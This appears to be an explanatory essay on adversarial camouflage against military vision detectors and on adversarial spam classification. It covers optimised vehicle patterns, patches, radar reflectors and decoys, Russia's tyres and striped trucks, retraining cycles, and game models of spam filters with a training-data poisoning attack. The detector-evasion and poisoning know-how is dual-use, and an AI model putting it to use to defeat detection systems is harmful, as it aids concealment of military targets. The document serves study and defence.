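An opponent could replace nets and branches with a surface pattern, found by computer search, that lowers a particular detector's score the most. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, tested such patterns in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. They scored the detectors by average precision at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5.

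The overhead pictures show cars in New Zealand at 12.5 centimetres per pixel. Faster R-CNN scored 98.3 on the original pictures, 18.3 when each car's pattern imitated the ground around it, and 27.5 when the pattern imitated something common in that kind of scene, such as trees. A more recent detector, ViTDet, fell from 97.8 to 13.7 and 11.1 on the same two types of camouflage. On ground-level photographs, the two detectors scored 85.6 and 91.4 without camouflage and between 12.5 and 19.2 with it.

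The patterns also worked on detectors that the researchers had not optimised them for. In the overhead pictures, those detectors' scores fell from at least 95 to between 11.4 and 38.6, so an opponent may not need a copy of the detector. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reached a similar result with a different kind of attack on a classifier of small everyday photographs. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who had to guess its design and training data still cut it to 18%.

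These losses are much larger than the ones in the Dutch test, but the attacker had an easier task. Fang and colleagues edited existing photographs, so each pattern had to work only from one angle and in one light, whereas a tank crew has to choose its paint beforehand. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't model a vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes in viewpoint, and that a vehicle painted to match its exact surroundings would need repainting whenever it moved.

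They ran a small physical test, projecting the patterns onto 3D-printed models and photographing the models with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly dropped. However, projecting light onto a model on a white board is very different from painting a vehicle and filming it from the air.

### Patches that give the vehicle away

Earlier research mostly used adversarial patches, which are panels with an optimised pattern that cover part of a vehicle or lie next to it. Their bright patterns may hide a vehicle from one detector but reveal it to another. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) pasted ten patches from earlier papers into satellite pictures and trained a second detector to find them, which it did almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999.

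Van Etten then made 24 new patches, some of them partly transparent, to see whether a patch could hide a vehicle without being conspicuous itself. A detector of cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone pictures had a mean F1 of 0.55 without patches and 0.38 with them. The patch detector averaged 0.68, so the patches were easier to find than the unpatched vehicles. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to spot.

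Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. The vehicle detector scored 0.25 and 0.38 against them, and the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten suggests that they looked too different from the ten patches in the patch detector's training set. So a defence that searches for known patterns can fail under distribution shift, like the detector it protects. It may also have more trouble with camouflage like that of Fang and colleagues, which covers the whole vehicle and is meant to blend in.

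Van Etten tested only digital patches. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study, also tested printed ones. The researchers put them on the roof of a Jeep and drove it around a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The patches sharply reduced detection accuracy when they were inserted digitally. One detector's mAP fell from 0.71 to 0.14 with a small patch and to 0.02 with a large one. The printed patches had no apparent effect, and the researchers could not find a single frame in which they worked as intended.

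The researchers suspect that scale is the cause. In a digital test, shrinking a patch or its background to 89.5% of the original size removed the effect, and a moving drone changes the apparent size of a patch by far more than that. They also caution that they judged some of the results by eye, that none of their detectors was state of the art, and that they did not explore printing methods systematically.

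Zhang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment a little differently. They report that the patches did disturb the detector at low altitude, making it detect the Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above roughly 100 feet. They conclude that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at real surveillance distances, so it could not be used on anything that moves. They add that an army often has cheaper ways to hide a vehicle.

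A patch's failures would probably come in clusters, with long gaps in between, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. This weakens their argument that even a patch that works in 99% of frames would reveal the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, which they say is enough for tracking software to follow it. At 30 frames per second, 3.3 seconds is correct only as an average.

Some evidence goes against the RAND result. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report that printed patches on car roofs reduced a detector's confidence in images taken from 40 and 60 metres up, above RAND's limit of 100 feet. Average confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level at 40 metres, and to between 21% and 75% at 60 metres. The caption to these results cites a 2022 paper by Du and co-workers, so the measurements may be older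 than Woo and Lee's paper. They cover three cars and one older detector, YOLOv3, and don't include how many cars the detector missed.

Woo and Lee also tested patches with random patterns, and the result supports RAND's point about cheaper methods. In digital tests, the detector's mAP fell from 56.2 on clean images to 6.0 with an optimised patch on each roof, and to 20.0 with a random patch of the same size. Covering the roof with a random pattern therefore caused almost three quarters of the drop that the optimised patch caused.

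Alexander Schwegmann, a camouflage researcher at Germany's Fraunhofer institute for optronics, expects optimised patterns to supplement ordinary camouflage, not replace it. In Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*, Schwegmann calls their effects "sometimes quite fragile in the real world", because they depend on geometry, distance and the type of sensor. Ordinary nets are also vulnerable, because manufacturers print them from a template and a detector can learn the repeating pattern as a sign that something is underneath. Schwegmann recommends more varied nets. Saab is a defence company, but the observation about templates applies to mass-produced nets in general.

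### Radar as a second sensor

A disguise that works against one sensor may fail against another. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the infrared camera missed a metal tank that other sensors could detect, because bare metal gives off little heat radiation and mostly reflects that of its surroundings. The multispectral camera, which records 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, falsely detected plastic tanks in woodland. The team combined the three detectors by counting an object if at least two sensors detected it, or if one sensor's confidence was above 75%. This raised the share of vehicles found from 62% for the best single sensor to 70%, and about 90% of the alarms were still correct.

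Combining sensors can also go wrong. Zhang and colleagues at RAND examined the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which carried a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. The researchers note that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. They recommend that software keep following an object even when its label changes.

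Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), the sensor that differs most from a camera, sends out microwaves from a satellite or aircraft and builds a picture from the echoes, which depend on an object's material and geometry. It works at night and through cloud, and paint colour does not affect it. Russia painted several Black Sea warships to make their length and shape hard to judge in satellite photographs. According to Naval News' *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine*, software from the company Satim could still tell the classes of ship apart in a radar picture of Sevastopol. Satim itself puts the software's accuracy at over 90%. The article also suggests that the paint might fool a program that measures a ship's outline in ordinary photographs more easily than it fools an analyst.

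Vehicles can be camouflaged from radar with corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send microwaves straight back. Each reflector appears as a bright spot that can drown out the object beside it. Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors 1 foot wide in radar pictures of military vehicles. The detector's mAP fell from 57% to 32% when the reflectors were on the vehicles, but did not change when they were scattered at random. Retraining on pictures with reflectors raised mAP to 56%. This recovery was almost complete, unlike the one in the Dutch test, probably because the detector was trained on the same simulated reflectors it was later tested on. The researchers add that reflectors are a poor way to hide something, since a bright spot in a radar picture shows an analyst where to look.

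Decoys use the same effect in reverse. A canvas or plastic tank may look right in a photograph but return the wrong radar echo, so a convincing decoy has to imitate the echo too. In June 2026 the Danish armed forces tested several methods of concealment and decoys, including metal decoys built to produce the echo of a real vehicle, against the radar satellites of the Finnish company ICEYE. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* reports that telling decoys from real vehicles takes good image quality, repeated passes from different angles, and recognition software trained on radar images.

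ICEYE is describing its own product, and it doesn't say how many decoys its system recognised or how many real vehicles it mistook for decoys. It says both sides kept the data, which the Danes will use to improve their concealment and recognise enemy decoys, and ICEYE will use to refine its classifier.

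## Tyres, painted aircraft and striped trucks in the Russia-Ukraine war

A test on a fixed set of camouflaged vehicles can't show what happens when two sides keep responding to each other, as Russia and Ukraine have since at least 2023. Photographs and official statements show what each side tried and roughly when, but no public measurement shows how well Russia's tyres, painted aircraft and stripes or Ukraine's retraining worked.

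### Tyres and painted outlines, 2023

On 28 August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. The bomber was at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border that Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked many times. Tyres also appeared on Tu-160 bombers at the base and later on other aircraft, such as the Su-34 combat jet, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024).

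Some observers took the tyres for crude armour against drones, but The War Zone, a defence news site, argued that Russia more likely wanted to confuse image-matching seekers. Such a seeker is a camera in a missile's nose that compares the view ahead with a stored library of targets. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which find their targets with infrared cameras, and had begun to fire a version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly does the same. Tyres break up the long, smooth shape of a wing, and they may also change the infrared image because rubber warms and cools at a different rate from aluminium.

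Russia also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, next to a real Tu-95 covered in tyres. At a naval base, someone painted the outline of a submarine and added a fake sail, the tower that rises from the hull.

Tyres can make a detector miss a real bomber, which lowers recall, while a painted outline can make it report a bomber that isn't there, which lowers precision. The tyres behave like covariate shift, as does a net over a tank. The outlines change p(y|x), because a bomber-shaped patch of an airfield is now sometimes only concrete. An analyst could identify an outline from several days of satellite pictures, since it casts no shadow and never moves, but a missile makes only one approach.

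### Schuyler Moore's argument for retraining by users

Schuyler Moore gave the best-known explanation of the tyres a year later, on 13 September 2024, at a panel held by the Washington think tank CSIS. Moore was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In CSIS's transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore says that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a plane in pictures taken from above if there are tyres on its wings.

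Moore's remarks confirm that tyres can confuse such models, but they don't establish why Russia used them or whether they ever protected an aircraft. Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example", did not name Russia, and gave no figures for any model. The War Zone overstated the remarks when it announced in its headline that the US military had confirmed its theory.

Moore saw the tyres as an example of a larger problem, the distance between the people who build a model and the people who use it. Developers may update a model only twice a year. When the enemy starts covering equipment with tarpaulins or switches to other vehicles between updates, the analyst who notices has no way to tell the developers to look for something different.

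Moore wanted analysts to be able to label new pictures themselves and use those labels to retrain an existing model, but did not want Central Command to set up its own development team. An analyst who spotted tyres on a wing would start labelling at once, so that the model could learn the altered shape or the new colouring on top of the wings.

If repairing the model takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day, and the model fails again. In Moore's words, the military then spends "inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain". The moderator, Gregory Allen, cited his colleague Kateryna Bondar, who studies AI in the war in Ukraine, as saying that Russian tactics change every week, so the models have to change every week too. Allen said developers of self-driving cars don't have this problem because stop signs stay red from week to week.

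Moore called the idea a hypothesis that might be wrong, and Central Command planned to test it in October 2024. About 100 companies had offered tools for adjusting a vision model with little or no programming, and Central Command chose five of them for trials with five groups of its own staff. The companies could not speak to the users during the trial, because Moore wanted to know whether someone at a forward post could manage without an engineer nearby. The users were to grade the tools mainly on ease of use and less on detection. Such a trial can show that analysts can retrain a model, but it is a weaker test of whether the retrained model finds the aircraft.

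Moore also limited the proposal to threats that change quickly. For targets that stay the same, Moore praised the centrally built Maven models from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

An analyst can label a fast-changing threat only after someone has noticed it. Noticing it is easy at an airfield where everyone knows bombers are parked, but much harder on a long road. Retraining quickly also leaves less time for testing. Alex Miller, chief technology officer for the US Army's chief of staff, told the same panel that a user who gets one really bad answer will never trust the system again. A model that an analyst retrained that afternoon on a few dozen pictures seems more likely than most to give such an answer.

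### Why the Spider's Web losses don't settle whether tyres work

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian air bases with small drones smuggled into Russia in trucks. The operation, called Spider's Web, destroyed bombers that had tyres across their fuselages. Whether this shows that the tyres failed depends on who or what was aiming the drones.

Human pilots outside Russia steered the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks, watching live video from a camera on each one, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. An open-source autopilot called ArduPilot kept the drones stable despite the network delay. It also kept them on course when a pilot briefly lost the signal, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025).

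The role of AI is much less certain. The SBU released pictures that mark particular points on the aircraft as targets, and its footage shows drones hitting those points. However, the pictures would be just as useful for briefing a human pilot. By several accounts, SBU teams worked out the weak points from old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums, such as the one at Poltava. CSIS infers that images of these museum aircraft "likely served as training data" for vision models on the drones. Chatham House mentions the museum training but attributes it only to "reports". CSIS adds that nobody has publicly confirmed that any drone used AI to strike autonomously.

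The state of the technology at the time is also evidence against a large role for AI. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published the day after the attack, found that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer called machine vision on front-line drones still "raw" and said the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. However, a special operation with 18 months of preparation may have had better equipment.

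Estimates of the losses vary widely. The SBU claimed 41 aircraft. The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) collected independent counts, including one by the Ukrainian group DeepState, which found attacks on 25 aircraft in the SBU's video. The Insider considers it most credible that the attack put 12 to 14 strategic bombers out of service, at least temporarily.

Even an exact count wouldn't show whether the tyres could fool a detector, because a pilot watching a video feed can recognise a bomber with tyres on it. If a vision model did help the pilots, its effect can't be separated from their skill. The drones also carried ordinary cameras, while the tyres may have been meant to confuse the infrared seekers on cruise missiles. A useful test would run one detector on pictures of the same aircraft from the same angles, with and without tyres, and compare how many it found.

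### Striped trucks, May to July 2026

By the spring of 2026 Ukraine was hunting Russian supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Its drones included the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs about $6,000. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the Hornet's operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it without further steering. One person might therefore supervise several drones at once. If the software doesn't flag a truck, an operator watching several video feeds may never look at it.

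In late May, pictures of Russian trucks with bold white stripes began to circulate on social media. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, published on 1 June, Newdick (2026) reported that the paint covered most of the outside of Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks, including the wheels and tyres. The British navy used a similar style, called dazzle paint, in the First World War to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

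Newdick's article already shows a second pattern, with leaf-like swirls, as well as the zebra stripes, so the two must have appeared within days of each other. RFE/RL treats the swirls as a possible next step after the "earlier zebra stripes". Russia may have changed the design in response to something, or two units may have painted their trucks differently.

Unlike nets, these stripes make a truck easier for people to spot, so painting them makes sense only if the painters expected software to do the searching. The trucks therefore fit Sethi and Kantardzic's description of adversarial drift, in which the change depends on the classifier, better than a netted tank does. The stripes don't show that Russia had captured or tested a Ukrainian model.

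Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that stripes on a truck would certainly affect a detector's performance if its training pictures didn't include them. Forest green paint and the letter Z, the symbol of the invasion, are obvious cues that a truck is Russian.

The obvious fix, a detector that ignores paint and accepts anything shaped like a truck, would also flag civilian vehicles, which use the same roads as the Russian trucks. De Cubber warned against loosening a military detector in this way, saying that one trained on military buses should not start to report school buses.

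Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", so that it no longer resembles the images the classifier was trained on, though people still recognise it easily. To restore the classifier, he said, Ukraine would have to retrain it on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern. Any one paint job would therefore work only for a short time. Humphreys repeated in July, in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), that striped trucks were unlikely to appear in training data. The laboratory added that human operators still flew the drones, but that AI would soon take on more of the work.

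Humphreys's figure of thousands of images may be too high. Edited photographs alone recovered part of the lost performance in the Dutch camouflage experiment, and white stripes are easy to describe to an image editor. Developers could also generate hundreds of random patterns in advance to teach the detector that the paint on a military truck can vary. It is unclear whether this would cover every design a painter could invent, and Newdick has the same reservation about "infinite" dazzle patterns.

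The paint has other weaknesses. Newdick notes that a detector could be trained to recognise the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Russia could then paint stripes on wrecks too. An infrared camera may not register the pattern, especially at longer wavelengths. According to a comment in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, the outcome depends partly on the quality of the sensors, how a drone combines them with thermal cameras, and whether the paint also reduces a truck's heat signature.

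Ukraine has said little about its response. A spokesman for Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that Russia was "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but would not discuss specifics. He also said that a human always authorises a strike.

### Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs

Ukraine has built two platforms where developers can train models on pictures from the war. When the government opened its combat data to partners in March 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that Ukraine must defeat Russia "in every technological cycle", RBC-Ukraine reported.

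The older of the two is the Brave1 Dataroom, whose launch *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported in January. It runs on software from Palantir, which also built the Maven Smart System. According to *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine), it contains ordinary and thermal images of airborne targets, especially the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Service members collect the images, and the ministry promised to expand the collection gradually. More than 100 companies had access by June, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine). The images cover different weather, times of day and sensors, which should help against shifts that the enemy doesn't cause, but they are of little use for recognising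 a truck painted with stripes.

Avengers Labs is more relevant to vehicles. It holds 5 million frames with annotated targets, including tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. Most frames come from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to share battlefield information. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that it continuously adds new data with practical value in combat.

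The same page reports that a detection system trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry doesn't explain how it measured this. Measuring true recall would require counting every target in the video, including those that both the software and the analysts missed. The figure more likely means 70% of the targets that people found, which would leave out the best-camouflaged ones. A single average also can't show whether detection dropped in the weeks after Russia changed its paint.

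The size of the collection matters less for a new disguise than for an old one, because almost none of the 5 million frames show the new pattern. There is also far more footage than labels, since 5 million frames at 30 frames per second would make up only about 46 hours of continuous video. Adapting to a new disguise depends on how quickly someone notices it, labels examples, retrains the models and loads them onto the drones. The ministry says it adds data continuously but has given no timetable for the later steps.

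Foreign companies face an additional delay. Britain gained access to Avengers Labs under an agreement of 24 August 2026, and its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to apply. The companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the pictures. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and releases it late, to protect soldiers still fighting. If the delay is longer than the time Russia uses a paint scheme, the companies will always be training on camouflage that Russia has already abandoned.

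In late November 2026 the ministry decided to merge the two platforms. Avengers Labs will become the main place for training and testing, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026). By then, more than 130 companies in the Dataroom had built over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей* (2026). The merger should shorten the path from combat video to updated recognition software, according to the same article.

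### Retraining time against the life of a disguise

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows why the length of that path matters. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles in camouflage it has trained on and 40% of vehicles in new camouflage. The enemy changes its camouflage every 8 weeks. Retraining takes R weeks, counted from the day the new camouflage appears to the day the drones carry the updated model. In each 8-week period, the detector then works at 40% for R weeks and at 90% for the rest:

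average recall = [40% × R + 90% × (8 − R)] / 8

If retraining takes 2 weeks, average recall is 77.5%. If it takes 6 weeks, the average is 52.5%. At 8 weeks or more it is 40%, and the army pays for constant retraining without improving recall, because each updated model arrives after the enemy has dropped the camouflage it was trained to detect.

The same calculation for other intervals gives these averages:

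| Enemy changes camouflage every | Retraining takes 1 week | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 77.5% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 8 weeks | 83.8% | 77.5% | 52.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 26 weeks | 88.1% | 86.2% | 78.5% | 74.6% | 40.0% |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so a 1-week repair against a 4-week disguise gives the same result as a 2-week repair against an 8-week one. Computing time may be a small part of R, as it was for the Maven models in 2022, when overnight retraining was one step in a much longer recovery.

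Moore's scenario is harsher than the fixed schedule in the table, because the enemy waits until the repair works and then changes tactics the next day. If the repair takes six months, the detector works well on one day out of about 183, and average recall is 40.3%. Cutting the repair to two weeks raises the average only to 43.3%, but the same two-week repair gives 80% if the enemy needs eight weeks to respond. Letting analysts retrain their own models therefore helps mainly against an enemy that is slow to respond. Russia probably can't respond overnight, since it would first have to notice that drones were finding striped trucks again and then repaint them. Researchers on spam filters have analysed this kind of exchange as a formal game.

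The example also assumes that the enemy changes every vehicle at once. If only 5% of the trucks have the new paint, recall across all trucks falls from 90% to 87.5% before any retraining. A rare disguise gives the fleet little protection, but it works for longer because the defender has few examples to photograph and label.

Finally, the averages weight every week equally, so they overstate detection if an army saves a new disguise for its busiest weeks. If retraining takes 2 weeks and half of the truck journeys in each 8-week period fall in those 2 weeks, the detector finds 65% of the trucks instead of 77.5%.

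## The spam filter as a game against an adapting sender

Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words to their messages and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Engineers changed the filters by hand to catch these tricks, and spammers switched to others. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this exchange as a game in which each side has costs and gains. With such a model, an engineer can calculate how the sender will next disguise spam instead of waiting for examples.

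### What each side gains and pays

The filter in the model is a naive Bayes classifier, the standard choice for spam at the time. It counts how often each feature, such as the presence of a particular word, occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The score of a new message is the logarithm of the odds that it is spam:

score = ln [p(spam) / p(legitimate)] + sum over all features of ln [p(feature | spam) / p(feature | legitimate)]

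The method is "naive" because it treats the features as independent within each category. As a result, a given change to a message moves the score by the same amount whatever else the message contains.

The threshold for blocking a message depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In one of the paper's settings, the filter's owner gains 1 for each message sorted correctly, loses 1 for each spam message delivered and loses 10 for each legitimate message blocked. Blocking is then the better choice only if the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, so the owner has to be about 85% sure that the message is spam. If the loss for blocking a legitimate message rises to 1,000, the owner has to be 99.8% sure.

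The spammer gains when a message gets through and incurs a penalty for each feature changed. The penalty can represent money, effort or lost sales, since a message that no longer describes the product won't sell it. Legitimate senders don't change how they write.

### Three moves

An abstract message shows how the game goes:

1. The filter scores the message as if nobody were trying to fool it. The score is 2.0 above the threshold, so the filter blocks the message.
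2. The sender looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets the message through. Two changes lower the score by 1.2 and 0.9 and cost 1 each. A third lowers it by 2.1 and costs 3. Neither of the cheap changes is enough alone, but together they lower the score by 2.1 for a cost of 2. The sender makes both if getting through is worth more than 2, and otherwise leaves the message alone.
3. The filter scores the altered message again, this time on the assumption that senders disguise their spam in exactly this way.

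For the last move, the filter must account for how common the disguised message has become among spam. Suppose each easy change adds a word that occurs in 5% of untouched spam. By chance, only one in 400 otherwise identical spam messages would contain both words (0.05 × 0.05). Once senders add whichever word is missing, all of these messages contain both. The disguised message is now 400 times as common among spam as estimated from the training data, and no more common among legitimate mail. Multiplying the odds by 400 adds ln 400, or about 6.0, to the score, raising it from 0.1 below the threshold to 5.9 above it.

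This correction spares most legitimate mail, because a sender makes only as many changes as it takes to get a message through. The filter therefore treats a message as suspect only if removing one of its innocent-looking words would raise its score above the spam threshold.

A real filter uses a large vocabulary, and finding the combination of changes that takes the least effort is a form of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast general solution. The researchers' approximate methods mostly took less than 5 milliseconds per message.

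### Results on a linguistics mailing list

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. They simulated three kinds of sender. One added words and lost 1 unit of utility per word, another added words and lost 0.1 per character, and a third replaced words with synonyms from a lexical database and lost 1 per replacement. Getting a message through earned 20 units, so a sender could change up to 20 words or 200 characters before the losses outweighed the gain.

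The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through:

| What the sender does | Ordinary filter, penalty 10 | Adversary-aware filter, penalty 10 | Ordinary filter, penalty 1,000 | Adversary-aware filter, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – | 165 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

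Adding words cut the ordinary filter's recall from 80% to zero. The adversary-aware filter brought recall back to 81% and blocked no legitimate mail. Against synonyms, its recall recovered only to 66% at the lower penalty. No filter in the experiment blocked more than two legitimate messages.

These figures are a best case because the simulated sender followed exactly the plan that the researchers had built the filter to counter. The filter could therefore recover almost all of the loss.

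To test a change that no adversary causes, the researchers also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on a different collection of 1,431 e-mails. After the researchers corrected for the different share of spam, the filters did only slightly worse than filters trained on the second collection. The sender's deliberate changes hurt performance far more than this change of source.

### What happens after the third move

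A sender who expects the re-scoring can make the expensive change instead. The filter does not treat that change as a disguise, because two cheaper changes would have been enough, so it does not raise the message's spam score. In the example, the adversary-aware filter therefore raises the sender's cost of getting through from 2 to 3. That stops a sender who would gain 2.5 from the message, but not one who would gain 4.

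Dalvi and colleagues solve only one round of the game. A full solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. They prove that one exists in a simple version where every permitted change to a message reduces the sender's gain by the same amount. In general, though, there are far too many possible strategies to search.

They simulated further rounds with the sender who adds words, on the simplifying assumption that this sender always treats the filter as ordinary naive Bayes. Neither side settled on a fixed strategy. In one round the sender adds innocent words to spam, and the retrained filter then treats those words as signs of spam. The sender switches to other words, so the first ones become rare in spam again, and a round later they are once more the best words to add. When the penalty for blocking a legitimate message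 was 1,000, the filter's average score in the game kept alternating between two values.

The oscillation helps explain why the researchers say learners built for ordinary concept drift are not enough. Such learners allow for data that changes over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier itself. A filter that simply retrains on the latest mail learns to recognise words senders are about to abandon.

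This dependence also makes testing harder, as Sethi and Kantardzic point out, because the attackers in any existing dataset were responding to a different classifier or to none.

### How much each side has to know

The model assumes that both sides have complete information. The sender knows the filter's probabilities, and the filter's owner knows what each change costs the sender and what a delivered message is worth. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, but think each side can usually make a rough guess. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls the assumption unrealistic for security.

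If the owner in the example wrongly believes that getting through is worth only 0.9 to a sender, the owner will expect no sender to make even one change. The filter then makes no correction, and the disguised message gets through at 0.1 below the threshold. A later paper with the same short title, *Adversarial classification* (2018), drops the assumption of shared knowledge and treats the sender's choices as uncertain. If the owner allows a 10% chance that senders make both changes, and otherwise expects no changes, the owner would still expect the disguised message to be about 41 times as common among spam as before, and its score rises to 3.6 above the threshold.

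The model also assumes that the sender has not tampered with the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes an attack that tampers with the training data of the SpamBayes spam filter. The attacker sends messages full of dictionary words. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it gives every word in the dictionary a higher spam score, including the words that legitimate senders use.

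### Filters that commit first

Many later models use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. Here the filter's owner is the leader and chooses a filter by anticipating the sender's response. In the example, the owner could lower the threshold by 0.2. The message would then score 2.2 above the threshold, and neither the two easy changes nor the hard one would be enough to get it through. The sender would need the hard change plus an easy one, which would double the effort required from 2 to 4. The filter would also block any legitimate messages that score between the new threshold and the old one.

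Sometimes the sender has several equally good responses to a filter, and the filter's owner can't know which to expect. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) assumes the sender chooses the one that hurts the filter most. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) extends that model and uses four e-mail collections, including the 2,893 Ling-Spam messages that Dalvi and colleagues used in 2004. The spammers in these collections never saw the new filters, so any adaptation has to come from the model of the sender.

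In related work on "strategic classification," *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) describes spammers as wanting their mail delivered, rather than wanting to harm the filter for its own sake. The paper compares a filter's total losses over many rounds with those of the best fixed filter in hindsight, assuming that spammers would have adapted to that filter too. The difference is called Stackelberg regret, and it avoids judging the fixed filter on old spam from senders who never faced it.

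*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) treats only spammers as strategic. It notes that if all senders were treated that way, the best filter might work well only if legitimate senders also rewrote their mail to get past it, which would be absurd. Treating only spammers as strategic also makes learning easier. A legitimate message would have been the same under any filter, so the filter's owner can work out how a slightly different filter would have scored it. But a spammer might have written a different message for a different filter, so the owner can learn from a spam message only how well the deployed filter did.

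### Planning for the repair

In *Approaches to adversarial drift*, Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013) focused more on what happens after an attack succeeds. They introduced the idea of data nullification, the perfect imitation that retraining can't undo. They also proposed two changes to how engineers build malware classifiers, which Baqazi summarises in university slides of the same title. One is to train a separate classifier for each malware family, which limits how far one family's campaign can disturb the rest. The other is to ensure that the system always classifies an important example correctly once an analyst has labelled it, using a list of blocked and allowed files if necessary.

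Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect design tries to prevent nullification by hiding from the attacker which features matter, whereas Dalvi's sender knows the whole filter. It ranks the features by importance and assigns them alternately to two models. One model classifies the inputs, so an attacker can learn about it by sending test messages and seeing which get through. The other model's predictions are never visible to outsiders. An attacker who has learned to fool the visible model will usually fool the hidden one only partly, so the two start to disagree more often. The defender then obtains labels to check whether accuracy has really dropped, and retrains both models if it has.

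Predict-Detect faced a simulated attacker who studied and evaded each repaired classifier, five times in a row. On a collection of phishing and ordinary web pages, a classifier that nobody updated averaged 50.7% accuracy, about what guessing would give. One that immediately received the true label of every page averaged 95.7%. Predict-Detect reached 94.7% with labels for 5% of the pages. On the other three datasets, which included mouse movements by people and bots, its accuracy was between 90.5% and 96.8%.

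Half of the inputs in these tests were malicious, which is unusual in practice. When attacks are rare, most inputs chosen at random for labelling are harmless. In a test on artificial data, 10% of inputs were malicious, and only a tenth of the inputs collected after an alarm could be labelled. Choosing them at random gave an F1 of 0.72. Reserving up to half of the labels for inputs on which the two models disagreed raised it to 0.86.

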